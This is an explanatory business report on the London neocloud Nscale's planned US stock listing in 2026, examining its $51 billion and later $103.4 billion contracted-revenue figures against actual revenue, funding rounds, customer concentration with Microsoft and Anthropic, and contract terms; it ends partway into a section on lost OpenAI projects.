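# Nscale's planned US stock market listing and its $51 billion of contracted revenue

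## What is Nscale, and what did it tell investors in August 2026?

Nscale is a London company, founded in 2024, that builds data centres and rents out their computing power to firms that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). It mainly rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and that developers use to train and run AI models. Nearly all of its GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. Nscale spent most of 2026 preparing for a US initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

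The sale could come as early as September, with Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan advising, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* (7 August 2026), which relayed reporting by Bloomberg. Nscale led its pitch to investors with about $51 billion of contracted revenue, the total value of its signed customer contracts over their full terms, including those for services that haven't begun. Its actual revenue was much smaller, at roughly $33 million in 2025, about $37 million in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $100 million in the second. At the second quarter's pace, Nscale would need over a century to earn $51 billion, so nearly all of that money depends on capacity that the company had yet to switch on.

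Bloomberg attributed these numbers to people it did not name. On 21 August, it added that Nscale hoped to raise as much as $3 billion. PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) repeated Bloomberg's warning that deliberations were continuing and the details could change. Nscale did not immediately answer PYMNTS's request for comment. Nscale probably presented the figures at an investor day. It was already meeting prospective investors at the end of July and planned to present its listing to analysts and institutions in New York the following week, according to 界面's *AI云服务商Nscale推进IPO计划，目标估值或达250亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business news report. If the figures did come from that event, Nscale chose to show the $51 billion figure to possible buyers of its shares when the public had no filing to check it against.

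On 18 September, Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed an S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before an IPO. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, found from the commission's records that it had already received a confidential draft on 17 February and amended drafts in May, June and August. The table compares the August reports with what Rijo (2026) and Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, took from the public filing.

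| | Reports in August 2026 | S-1 of 18 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | about $33 million | $33.0 million |
| Revenue in the first half of 2026 | about $37 million, then over $100 million | $140.6 million |
| GPUs running | about 25,000 | 25,000 |
| GPUs active or under contract | nearly 289,000 | 461,000 |
| Contracted revenue | about $51 billion | $103.4 billion at 31 August |
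| Lead banks | Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan | the same two, with Morgan Stanley |
| Amount to raise | up to $3 billion | left blank |

The revenue figures are accurate to within rounding, which is some reason to trust the unnamed sources on the rest. The $51 billion is harder to check because the total changed so quickly. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) cites a later version of the prospectus, in which Nscale put the total at $38.0 billion for the end of 2025. *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 4 September the company was telling investors $103 billion, double the figure from four weeks earlier. Most of the increase came from a late August agreement worth up to $44.6 billion with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Without that agreement, the filing's total would be $58.8 billion. This is still above $51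 billion, though Nscale also signed a deal in the same week with the robot maker Figure AI for up to 100,000 GPUs. The August figure falls between the two dated totals but can't be confirmed exactly from either.

The Next Web's August article gave no figure for profit or loss, but Nscale disclosed in the S-1 that it lost $1.02 billion in the same six months in which it took in $140.6 million. Nscale did not sell shares in September either. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) noted that when Nscale amended the filing on 12 November, it still left the price range and the number of shares blank.

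### What a neocloud sells

FGS Global, a public affairs firm that lobbies for Nscale in Washington, registered Nscale with the U.S. Senate in April 2026 as a "Neocloud company". A neocloud mainly rents out AI chips in data centres. A general cloud provider such as Microsoft Azure also rents out GPUs, but it offers storage, databases, ordinary servers and hundreds of other services too. Nscale prefers to call itself a "hyperscaler", a term the industry usually reserves for the largest general clouds. Trade journalists have mostly not adopted that label. Data Centre Magazine's *TOP 10*, for example, listed Nscale among leading neoclouds in August 2026.

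A data centre first needs land with a supply of electricity. It can hold only as many chips as it can power and cool, so the industry measures its size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of 1,000 megawatts each. At Nscale's project in Sines, Portugal, 12,600 of Nvidia's GB300 chips will draw around 20 MW at first, with seawater for cooling, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, roughly the draw of a small electric heater.

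The building on the land has a cooling plant and houses the GPUs. Nvidia sells these in large cabinets that each act almost as a single machine. For its biggest projects, Nscale has ordered the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs. A fast internal network joins the cabinets, because training a large AI model splits the work among thousands of chips that must continually exchange results. If the network is slow, chips sit idle waiting for results while the customer pays for them.

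Nscale also runs two widely used programs for its customers, Kubernetes, which starts applications on many machines and restarts them when they fail, and Slurm, which queues large jobs and assigns machines to each. Another tool helps developers improve the instructions they give to AI models, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO*. Some customers reserve a whole cluster with the control software in place, while others take the bare machines and run their own choice of software, according to the research firm Sacra's *Nscale*. The company's trade mark entry in the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/009* (2026) also covers more basic services, including server hosting and the rental of data centre facilities, where a tenant may bring its own equipment.

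The large contracts run for years. A neocloud has to pay for the site, the building and the chips before it collects any rent, and GPUs lose value as Nvidia releases better ones. A customer that commits for years takes on part of that risk, and the neocloud can borrow against the contract. Because these contracts cover years of rent and are signed before construction, their total value can be much larger than the neocloud's sales.

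The Next Web reported in August that Nscale had 831 MW of capacity and was aiming for 10 GW. Bloomberg later put the target at about 11 GW. At the Sines ratio of power to GPUs, 25,000 GPUs would draw about 40 MW, so the 831 MW can hardly be power that Nscale's own chips were using at the time.

Nscale's main selling point is that it owns every layer of its business, but this described the campuses it planned to build better than the sites that earned its revenue in the first half of 2026. Deutscher reported that four of the five Nscale facilities operating at the time of the September filing were colocation sites, which are buildings it shares with other organisations. According to The Next Web, the case for paying a premium for the shares is that one firm owns the power, the buildings, the chips and now the software, and so ought to build faster and keep more of the margin.

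### From crypto mining to AI

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a Melbourne company that mined cryptocurrency and provided infrastructure for mining. Bitcoin miners run banks of specialised computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. Because miners all compete for the same reward, success depends largely on finding cheap electricity and building halls that can keep hot machines running. An AI data centre needs both, along with denser cooling and far better networking, and its customers will not tolerate interruptions. Converting a mining site therefore takes work, but a miner with a good grid connection already has what takes longest to get.

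Josh Payne, Nscale's founder and chief executive, was also a founder of Arkon and had earlier worked in coal mining. The business took its present name in May 2024, according to Rijo, though Caproasia's *UK AI Infrastructure Startup Nscale Plans for IPO in 2026* dates a first investment of $30 million to December 2023. In May 2026, to prepare for the listing, the owners placed the British operating group and Arkon Energy, from which Nscale was spun out, under a new English parent, Nscale Limited. Nscale Limited is to become a public company, Nscale plc, before the offering closes.

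British ministers took an early interest in Nscale. The government had promised in January 2025 to back national champions in AI, and Computer Weekly traced how it went from mentioning the company in passing in ministerial speeches to quoting its chief executive in official press releases. Nscale has called itself the UK's "only full stack sovereign AI infrastructure provider", where "sovereign" means roughly that the computers are in the country and subject to its laws. But Bloomberg's August report singled out Norway and West Virginia.

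### The funding rounds

Nscale raised $155 million in December 2024 in its first large sale of shares to private investors, including Sandton Capital Partners. *Neocloud Nscale hires Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan as it plans IPO* (2026), from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, lists this round without a valuation.

Nscale's next funding round, in September 2025, was seven times larger, raising $1.1 billion. It was a Series B, the second of the main start-up funding rounds, and Nscale described it as the largest Series B in European history. Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, led the round, and the other investors included Nvidia, Dell, Nokia and Fidelity. Two months earlier, Aker and Nscale had announced a joint data centre in Norway with OpenAI as its main customer. Aker invested $285 million, partly in cash and partly in the land for that site, and received 9.3% of Nscale, according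 to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Those figures imply a value of almost $3.1 billion for the whole company, which agrees with the valuation of around $3.1 billion that Wang and Vinn (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say*.

Within days Nscale raised another $433 million from Nvidia, Dell, Nokia, funds managed by Blue Owl and others. It used a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), under which investors pay at once and receive their shares when the company next sets a share price.

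Nscale set that price in March 2026, when it raised $2 billion in its Series C at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries led the round, and the other backers included Nvidia, Dell, Nokia, Lenovo, Citadel, Jane Street and Point72. According to Nscale (2026), the $2 billion includes the $433 million SAFE, so the new money was closer to $1.6 billion, and adding the announced sums together counts the SAFE twice. Counting it once, the rounds from December 2023 onwards come to about $3.3 billion, including the value of Aker's land.

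The valuation had risen almost fivefold in under six months, probably in large part because Nscale's contracts had reached $38.0 billion by the end of 2025. Revenue was only $33 million in the year it had just finished, too little to explain the rise. Investors were already pricing Nscale on business it had signed but not yet delivered, five months before it presented $51 billion of contracted revenue to investors in New York. Nvidia, Dell and Lenovo, which were among the earlier investors, also stood to gain because they sell the kind of equipment that Nscale buys.

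### New directors and Anyscale

Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, the banks in the August report, had worked with Nscale since at least January, when they were helping to arrange its Series C. By early February, Nscale had also hired them for the IPO. Three directors joined Nscale's board and three others left on 25 February 2026, eight days after the company submitted its confidential draft to the regulator, according to Companies House's *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED*, the official British register entry.

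Sheryl Sandberg was chief operating officer of Meta, which owns Facebook, and before that an early executive at Google. Nick Clegg was deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom and later Meta's president of global affairs. Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo, sits on the boards of Costco and Berkshire Hathaway and has the most experience of the three as a director of large listed companies. They joined Payne, Rael Nurick, Jacob Leschly and Øyvind Eriksen, the chief executive of Aker. At the time of the Series C, Aker also agreed to fold the two companies' Norwegian joint venture into Nscale, while remaining a leading shareholder.

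Sandberg has compared Nscale and its chief executive to the early Facebook. The comparison is useful for promoting a share sale, but it describes the business poorly. Facebook could add each user at little extra cost, whereas Nscale needs more chips, power and floor space for every new customer.

Software is the one layer where that is less true. At the end of July 2026, Nscale agreed to add to its software by buying the American firm Anyscale for about $1.65 billion. Anyscale sells a commercial version of Ray, an open-source program that lets developers write an AI job once and spread it over many machines without managing each of them. The paid version is easier to use and adds tools for monitoring how the machines perform. Nscale presumably wants Anyscale because better software gets more work out of the same GPUs, and because customers that have built their systems around a provider's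 tools find it harder to leave when their contracts end. The price was nearly twelve times Nscale's revenue for the first half of 2026 and equal to about half of all the equity it had raised in its funding rounds up to March.

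## What does "$51 billion in contracted revenue" measure?

Nscale's $51 billion total includes the full value of each contract from the day it is signed, as The Next Web explained in August. Nscale will receive the full amount only if it delivers everything it has promised and every contract runs its full term. The total is a reasonable guide to how much computing power customers have ordered, but a poor one to next year's income, because two contracts of equal value add the same amount even if one starts next month and the other in 2028.

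### One contract from signature to revenue

Suppose a customer agrees to rent a cluster of GPUs for six years at $1 billion a year. Nscale will build the cluster in two halves, with the first ready 18 months after signing and the second six months later. These terms are invented, but Nscale's large contracts follow roughly this pattern.

On the day Nscale signs the contract, its contracted revenue rises by $6 billion, but its revenue and profit don't change. It may still need the building, the grid connection, the chips and the loans to pay for them.

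Some customers pay part of the price in advance, which helps the supplier to build. CoreWeave, a larger American neocloud, took in $2.1 billion of such advances in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operating cash flow, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. Accountants record an advance as a liability, not revenue, until the supplier has provided the service it owes in return.

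When the first half of the cluster is ready, the customer tests it and decides whether to accept it. Under one of Nscale's agreements with Anthropic, the service term for each tranche (an instalment of capacity) begins only when Anthropic accepts that tranche, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). How much Nscale can collect from Anthropic also depends on whether it keeps the service available afterwards.

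Once the service has started, the customer has to pay for the capacity it reserved even if it leaves the chips idle. Lawyers call this "take-or-pay", and Nscale told investors in its September filing that its contracts work this way. The contracts fix the customer's price and give Nscale a predictable income for years. They protect Nscale if a customer needs fewer chips than it expected, but not if Nscale finishes a data hall late, because the customer doesn't have to pay until the service starts.

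Nscale then recognises revenue, or records it as earned, each month as it provides the service. The table shows the invented contract through to its end, in billions of dollars, with each half counted as active from the day the customer accepts it.

| Time since signing | Contracted revenue | Active contracts | Revenue recognised so far | Revenue still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
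| 18 months: first half accepted | 6.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 24 months: second half accepted | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.25 | 5.75 |
| 60 months | 6.00 | 6.00 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| 96 months: contract over | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 0 |

Two years after signing, Nscale has recognised only 4% of the contract's value, even though everything has gone to plan and the customer has its whole cluster. A low ratio of revenue to contracted revenue is therefore normal for a young neocloud, but it would be a sign of trouble if the contracts stayed in the first row for longer than the company had planned.

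### What goes into the total

In its September filing, Nscale called the figure "active and contracted" total contract value and separately reported the value of its active contracts. US accounting rules don't define total contract value, so companies set their own definitions, and two neoclouds can publish totals that look alike but include different things.

The rules do define remaining performance obligations, which roughly correspond to the last column of the table. They cover the price of services that a customer has committed to buy and the supplier has yet to provide. A company must leave out optional extra capacity that the customer hasn't ordered. It must generally also leave out variable fees that it might later have to reverse and any years that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. If a contract gives the customer control of particular machines, it may count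 as a lease, and a separate standard applies. Companies that report remaining performance obligations must also give a timetable for turning them into revenue, usually in bands of a year or two, which is often more useful to an investor than the total.

Contracted revenue can exceed remaining performance obligations when a contract has a maximum value that the customer hasn't fully committed to pay. Nscale's largest contracts have such maximums. Anthropic's agreements are worth "up to" $44.6 billion, and Rijo found that Microsoft's and Anthropic's together are worth up to $88.4 billion. Nscale probably counts these at or near their maximum. Subtracting Anthropic's maximum from the $103.4 billion in the September filing leaves $7.8 billion more than the total in the early August filing, a plausible amount for the other contracts Nscale signed in between. If that is right, the $103.4 billion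 is close to the most that the signed contracts could bring in, and any shortfall in delivery would reduce it.

Most of the uncertainty is about delivery. Shortly before the public filing, The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* noted that Nscale had not publicly disclosed how much of the total depended on construction milestones, available capacity or other conditions. Much of it probably does, because Nscale has to build before it can serve most of its customers.

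A letter of intent is weaker than any of these contracts because it usually commits neither side. Microsoft signed one in March for capacity at Nscale's West Virginia site and withdrew during the summer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Nscale describes its total as "active and contracted", which should exclude letters of intent.

Some companies subtract revenue from their contract totals as they earn it, while others keep counting the full original value. The choice has made almost no difference for Nscale so far, because its revenue from January 2024 through September 2026 was about $360 million, or 0.3% of the November total.

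### The total from December to November

Nscale has published three dated totals, and the August press reports give a fourth. The amounts below are in billions of dollars. The 31 August figures come from the September filing and the November figures from the amended filing.

| Date | Contracted revenue | Active contracts | Signed but not started | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 38.0 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 1.3% |
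| Early August 2026 | about 51 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 31 August 2026 | 103.4 | 2.6 | 100.8 | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | 105.8 | 6.4 | 99.4 | 6.0% |

Most of the growth in the total came in August 2026, when Nscale added about $52 billion, mostly from Anthropic. It had added about $13 billion in the first seven months of the year, and it added only $2.4 billion in the ten weeks after August. Extrapolating from the August figures would have badly overestimated the November total.

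Active contracts, by contrast, grew by $2.1 billion in the first eight months of the year and by $3.8 billion in the next ten weeks, so the value of contracts signed but not started fell slightly, from $100.8 billion to $99.4 billion. This is the better news in the November filing, since investors who already believe in the demand mostly want to see Nscale deliver. Even so, about 94% of contracted revenue was still in contracts that had not started.

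Nscale's third-quarter revenue of about $167 million, or $668 million at an annual rate, gives a rough idea of how much revenue $6.4 billion of active contracts should produce. The quarterly figure is the difference between the company's estimate of $307.5 million for the nine months to the end of September and the $140.6 million it had reported for the first half. EconoTimes cautioned that Nscale had not finished closing its books for the quarter and that its auditor, KPMG, had neither audited nor reviewed the estimate.

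Dividing the $2.6 billion of active contracts at the end of August by $668 million gives a little under four years. Active contracts may therefore be shorter than Nscale's average, which The Energy Mag gave as 5.7 years. Or Nscale may have switched on more capacity in September, which would have raised the quarter's revenue but not the August total.

If the $6.4 billion also runs for four to 5.7 years, it should bring in $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion a year, or about $280 million to $400 million a quarter. That would be roughly double the third quarter's revenue, and Nscale's next few quarterly results will show whether it earns that much. Revenue would lag well behind these estimates if Nscale counts a whole contract as "active" when the first tranche goes live, with most of the chips still to come.

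### The $18.1 billion year

Stanciuc reported in September that Nscale presented the total to investors as annual revenue of about $18.1 billion and adjusted earnings of around $13.6 billion. Nscale called these figures illustrative rather than formal guidance.

The annual revenue figure of $18.1 billion appears to be $103.4 billion divided by an average contract term of 5.7 years. Reaching it would require every contract to be running at the same time, with all capacity delivered and accepted and every customer paying in full. The calculation also treats all the contracts as equally long, so the actual peak could be somewhat above or below $18.1 billion.

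The prices behind the figure seem ordinary. Dividing $18.1 billion by the 461,000 GPUs that Nscale had active or under contract gives about $39,000 per GPU per year, or $4.50 an hour. Dividing annualized third-quarter revenue by the roughly 25,000 GPUs that Nscale had running gives about $3 an hour. The comparison is crude because the number of running GPUs probably changed during the quarter. A higher price per GPU is believable, since many of the GPUs still to come are Nvidia's newer and faster Vera Rubin model.

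It is harder to believe that all 461,000 will run at once. Nscale's annualized third-quarter revenue was less than 4% of $18.1 billion, so it would have to grow 27-fold. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew by 168% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is very fast for a company of its size. At that rate Nscale would reach $18.1 billion in a little over three years, at the beginning of 2030. Nscale is growing faster than that now, but from a much smaller base. If it did take until 2030, some of the contracts running today would be close to expiring, and the contracts might never all run in the same year.

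The earnings figure needs more caution. Earnings of $13.6 billion on revenue of $18.1 billion would be a margin of 75%. "Adjusted earnings" in this industry usually leaves out interest, tax and depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear and ageing of equipment. If Nscale's figure does too, it excludes the cost of the chips and of the loans that pay for them, which are a neocloud's largest costs. The remaining costs are mainly electricity, rent, maintenance and staff. A neocloud whose data halls are full might well keep those to a quarter of revenue. Nscale hasn't done so yet. In the first half of 2026, its direct costs were higher than its revenue, even before depreciation.

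So the illustrative year describes Nscale's business after construction is finished, without accounting for how much construction costs or how long it takes. An investor could reasonably use it as a ceiling for the contracts already signed. To use it as a forecast for any particular year, they would need a construction schedule, which neither number includes.

### What a delay costs

The later a payment arrives, the less it is worth today. An investor who wants a return of 12% a year would pay about 89 cents now ($1 divided by 1.12) for $1 due in a year. Discounting each payment this way and adding up the results gives the present value of a contract.

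Take the invented contract again, in a simpler form, with the whole cluster ready on the same day and $1 billion due at the end of each of the six years that follow. Its present value on the planned opening day is

1/1.12 + 1/1.12² + … + 1/1.12⁶ = $4.11 billion.

If the opening is delayed by a year and the customer still takes the full six years, every payment arrives a year later. The present value falls by about 11%, from $4.11 billion to $3.67 billion (4.11/1.12), while contracted revenue stays at $6 billion.

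| Opening | Present value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| On time | $4.11 billion | none |
| Six months late, full six-year term | $3.88 billion | 5.5% |
| One year late, full six-year term | $3.67 billion | 10.7% |
| Two years late, full six-year term | $3.28 billion | 20.3% |
| One year late, original end date kept | $3.22 billion | 21.7% |

The percentage of a contract's present value lost to a delay depends on the discount rate and the length of the delay. The contract's size and duration don't matter, as long as the full term is preserved. A one-year delay lowers present value by 7.4% at an 8% discount rate and by 13% at 15%. Investors tend to demand higher returns from riskier companies, so the same delay would reduce the value of Nscale's contracts by a larger percentage than Microsoft's.

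As the last row shows, the damage from a delay depends heavily on when the service term starts. If the contract has a fixed end date, a supplier that is a year late loses that year's rent for good, and the damage doubles. Under the Anthropic agreement in which the term begins on acceptance, a late tranche still earns rent for its full term. However, Nscale bears the cost of waiting, and Anthropic can end up paying the price it agreed earlier for chips that are a year older relative to the market. Anthropic may not like that, which is one reason the right to terminate matters.

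These losses are in revenue alone, and the effect on profit can be far larger. Suppose Nscale had already spent $3.5 billion on the building and chips by the planned opening day. Ignoring running costs, the contract would have been worth $0.61 billion more than it cost if the site had opened on time. A one-year delay removes $0.44 billion of that, or almost three quarters, because Nscale has already paid for the idle machines but receives the rent meant to cover them a year late. If Nscale learned of the delay before ordering the chips, it could postpone that spending too and avoid most of the loss. A late transformer or grid connection is therefore most expensive when it holds up a hall already full of chips.

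The same arithmetic applies to waiting that Nscale has planned from the beginning, so contracted revenue is worth considerably less than its face value even if it arrives on schedule. If all $103.4 billion came in evenly over 5.7 years, starting on average 18 months after the date of the total, its present value at a 12% discount rate would be about $61 billion. The 18 months is an assumption, and Nscale would still have to pay all its costs out of the $61 billion.

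### CoreWeave's timetable

CoreWeave is the most useful comparison because its contract total is similar in size and it has been listed on the stock market since 2025. It calls this total "revenue backlog", which includes its remaining performance obligations and other amounts it expects to earn from committed contracts.

*CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports CoreWeave's backlog at the end of June 2026. Nscale's total was almost the same two months later, but CoreWeave was already providing a good part of the service it had sold. Its second-quarter revenue was $2.575 billion, about 25 times Nscale's.

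Both have grown since. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was $3.661 billion and its backlog reached about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). At that pace, CoreWeave would need nine years to earn its whole backlog, while Nscale would need nearly 160 years at its own third-quarter pace to earn its November total. Neither company will stay at its third-quarter pace, but the gap gives a fair sense of how much more Nscale has left to build than CoreWeave, relative to what each has sold.

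CoreWeave also said in early 2026 that it expected to recognise 36% of its backlog within 24 months and 75% within four years, according to Claw Times. The percentages deserve some caution because Claw Times is a little-known website, but they fit CoreWeave's results. Applied to the June backlog, 36% would be about $37 billion over two years, or an average of $18.7 billion a year. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026 and is growing quickly, so that average is easy to believe.

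Nscale could not keep to the same timetable. To recognise 36% of $103.4 billion by the end of August 2028, it would need about $37 billion of revenue in two years. The full total comes to $18.1 billion a year, so every contract would have had to be running in full from the start of September 2026, when only 2.5% of the total was active.

Nscale's own schedule suggests a much slower start. The chips for Anthropic are due to start coming online in late 2027, in the first of three buildings, and The Energy Mag gives the same timing for more than 66,000 GPUs that Nscale plans to install in Portugal. Even if all the other contracts ran in full from January 2027 and Anthropic's from January 2028, Nscale would have recognised about $22 billion by the end of August 2028, or 22% of the total. The real share will probably be lower, because the Portuguese chips are due to start about a year later than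 this assumes and Anthropic's three buildings will open one after another.

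## Who signed the contracts, and when could they leave?

Microsoft and Anthropic signed most of the contracts behind Nscale's total. The table divides up the $103.4 billion in the September filing.

| Customer | Contracted revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | up to $44.6 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | about $43.8 billion | 42% |
| All others | about $15.0 billion | 15% |

The others include the robot maker Figure AI and some AI developers that The Energy Mag mentioned without giving their names.

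Nscale's revenue so far has come from a few customers too. Microsoft provided about 73% of it in 2025, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. In the first half of 2026 the largest customer provided 52%, or about $73 million. Nscale didn't name that customer, but it may well be Microsoft again. The remaining customers paid about $67 million, which is nearly half of the total and twice Nscale's entire revenue for 2025. But customers other than Microsoft and Anthropic account for only about a seventh of the signed contracts.

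Neoclouds normally depend on a few customers, because few companies need tens of thousands of GPUs at a time. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Bloomberg estimated in March that Microsoft and Meta account for about half the sales of Nebius, a Dutch rival, according to 李, in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. Microsoft's business with these competitors is awkward for Nscale, because Microsoft knows what they charge and can give its next order to whichever of them builds fastest.

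### Microsoft's agreements

In September 2025, Nscale and Microsoft announced a site in Loughton, Essex, that was to house the UK's largest AI supercomputer, Computer Weekly reported. By 15 October, Nscale had made four deals with Microsoft in two months, the latest in Texas, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). Nscale said the deals totalled roughly 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in four countries.

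| Site | Announced | GPUs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton, England | September 2025 | about 31,000 | about $3.8 billion |
| Norway | September 2025 | 52,000 | $6.2 billion |
| Sines, Portugal | by October 2025 | about 12,600 | included with Texas |
| Texas | October 2025 | about 104,000 | $14 billion, with Portugal |

The values for Norway, Texas and Portugal come from European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO*. National Technology's *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips* gives the GPU numbers for Texas, where deliveries are due to begin in the third quarter of 2026, and Portugal, where they are due to begin in the first. The Loughton row is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other three sites from totals of 200,000 GPUs and $24 billion.

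The other value reported at the time was $24 billion, which CNBC and the Financial Times gave as a maximum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025). The $14 billion and $24 billion figures agree closely when divided by the number of GPUs. Texas and Portugal together come to $120,000 per GPU, Norway to $119,000, and all 200,000 GPUs to $120,000. The press was probably reporting the same price per GPU for different groups of sites. Over five or six years, $120,000 per GPU is $2.30 to $2.75 an hour, a little below the roughly $3 an hour that Nscale earned per running GPU in the third quarter of 2026.

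Nscale's own figure of $43.8 billion is almost $20 billion higher than the larger press estimate. It covers several agreements signed since late 2025, with terms running to 2033, so it probably includes deals signed after the October reports. Norway is the most likely source of the increase, because Microsoft took over a project there after OpenAI dropped out in April 2026. Any later agreement for newer chips would also cost more per GPU.

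Microsoft also has an option on another 700 MW in Texas. At the first phase's density and price, that would be about 300,000 GPUs and $36 billion. Adding this to the $24 billion would give $60 billion, far above the figure in the filing, so Nscale can't be counting the whole option at close to the first phase's price.

Nscale's total of $38.0 billion for the end of 2025 also suggests that the press figures were incomplete, since it is $14 billion more than reporters had attributed to Microsoft. Either other customers, perhaps including OpenAI, had signed for the difference by then, or Microsoft had committed to more than reporters knew. Microsoft's share may have fallen a little since September, because *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that it pulled out of the Loughton project in October.

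### Anthropic's agreements

Aker, a listed company with a large holding in Nscale, first confirmed the other big contract in August, when it announced that Nscale had won $45 billion of business but did not name the customer. Reuters then identified the customer as Anthropic, citing an unnamed source, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale named Anthropic in its September filing, and Anthropic described extensive commitments to Nscale in its own IPO prospectus, as Resvoll (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*. Since both parties have acknowledged the agreements in documents filed with the US regulator, there is little reason to doubt that they exist.

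Anthropic is to rent about 460 MW for six years at Monarch, Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia, taking capacity that Microsoft and Google had both declined. It will occupy the first of three buildings, which accounts for about a third of the 1.35 GW planned for the first phase. About 345,000 American homes draw 460 MW at any one time, according to a Bloomberg comparison cited by The Next Web. Nscale will fill the building with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

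The full $44.6 billion would be about $7.4 billion a year, or $620 million a month. Over the six years, the total is about $97 million per megawatt, compared with roughly $54 million for Microsoft's capacity in Texas and Portugal. Most of the difference is probably due to the newer chips, which cost more and do more work with the same power, though Anthropic's contract may also be longer than Microsoft's. Because the rent is higher, Nscale loses much more on an idle megawatt in West Virginia than on one in Texas.

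The words "up to" mean that $44.6 billion is a maximum. Nscale earns nothing from a tranche it never delivers, and may earn less than the full price for one that is often out of service. If it delivered only 90% of the capacity, it would miss out on about $4.5 billion of revenue, more than all the equity it had raised in its funding rounds up to March. The maximum may also include some capacity that Anthropic can turn down.

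### What has to happen before the money arrives

Anthropic can terminate its contract if Nscale fails to obtain financing for the campus, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese report from December. The project needs at least $30 billion of debt and equity, and Nscale disclosed in September that nobody had made a binding commitment to provide it.

A clause like this makes sense for Anthropic, which wants to learn early if the capacity isn't coming so it can order elsewhere. But it creates a circular problem for Nscale, because lenders want a firm contract with a strong customer, and this contract becomes firm only when the loans are in place. The usual solution is to sign the final documents together, so that the loan and the customer's commitment take effect on the same day. Until then, Nscale has a customer and an agreed price but can't rely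 on the income.

Nscale must then meet its deadlines. 东方财富网 reported that Anthropic can also leave if the project does not start operating on time, and 李 described specific milestones with the same consequence if Nscale misses them. Neither gave the dates or said whether Nscale has a grace period. Large building projects often run months late, so a contract that allows six months' delay is much safer than one that allows none.

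After the opening, Nscale must meet strict uptime standards, and Anthropic may terminate the contract if Nscale misses them. This limits the protection Nscale gets from take-or-pay, because Anthropic doesn't have to accept a cluster that keeps breaking down.

Less is known about what happens short of termination. Neither 李 nor 东方财富网 gives any prepayment, minimum payment in dollars or penalty for each day of delay, for Anthropic or for Microsoft. Such terms are common in large supply contracts and could change the value of these ones considerably:

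- A prepayment of 10% from Anthropic would give Nscale about $4.5 billion before the site opened, or 15% of the $30 billion it needs. Nscale would probably have to return the money if it failed to deliver.
- A minimum payment would show how much of the "up to" figure Anthropic must pay once the chips are running.
- A daily penalty would make a short delay more expensive than the lost rent alone, but it might also persuade Anthropic to wait instead of leaving.

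The US regulator lets companies black out terms in the contracts they publish if the terms are not material to investors and the company treats them as private. Companies often black out prices and penalty rates, so buyers of Nscale's shares may never see them.

Microsoft's contracts run until 2033, but less is documented about their other terms than about those of Anthropic's contracts. A delay would cost Nscale far more if 2033 is a fixed end date than if it is when the last site's full term runs out.

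### What became of the OpenAI projects

Nscale has already lost one large customer, OpenAI. In 2025 Nscale announced two projects with OpenAI as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. The Norwegian project was to be OpenAI's share of the site Nscale was developing with Aker, and the British one also involved Nvidia. Nscale cited both when it announced its Series B in September 2025.

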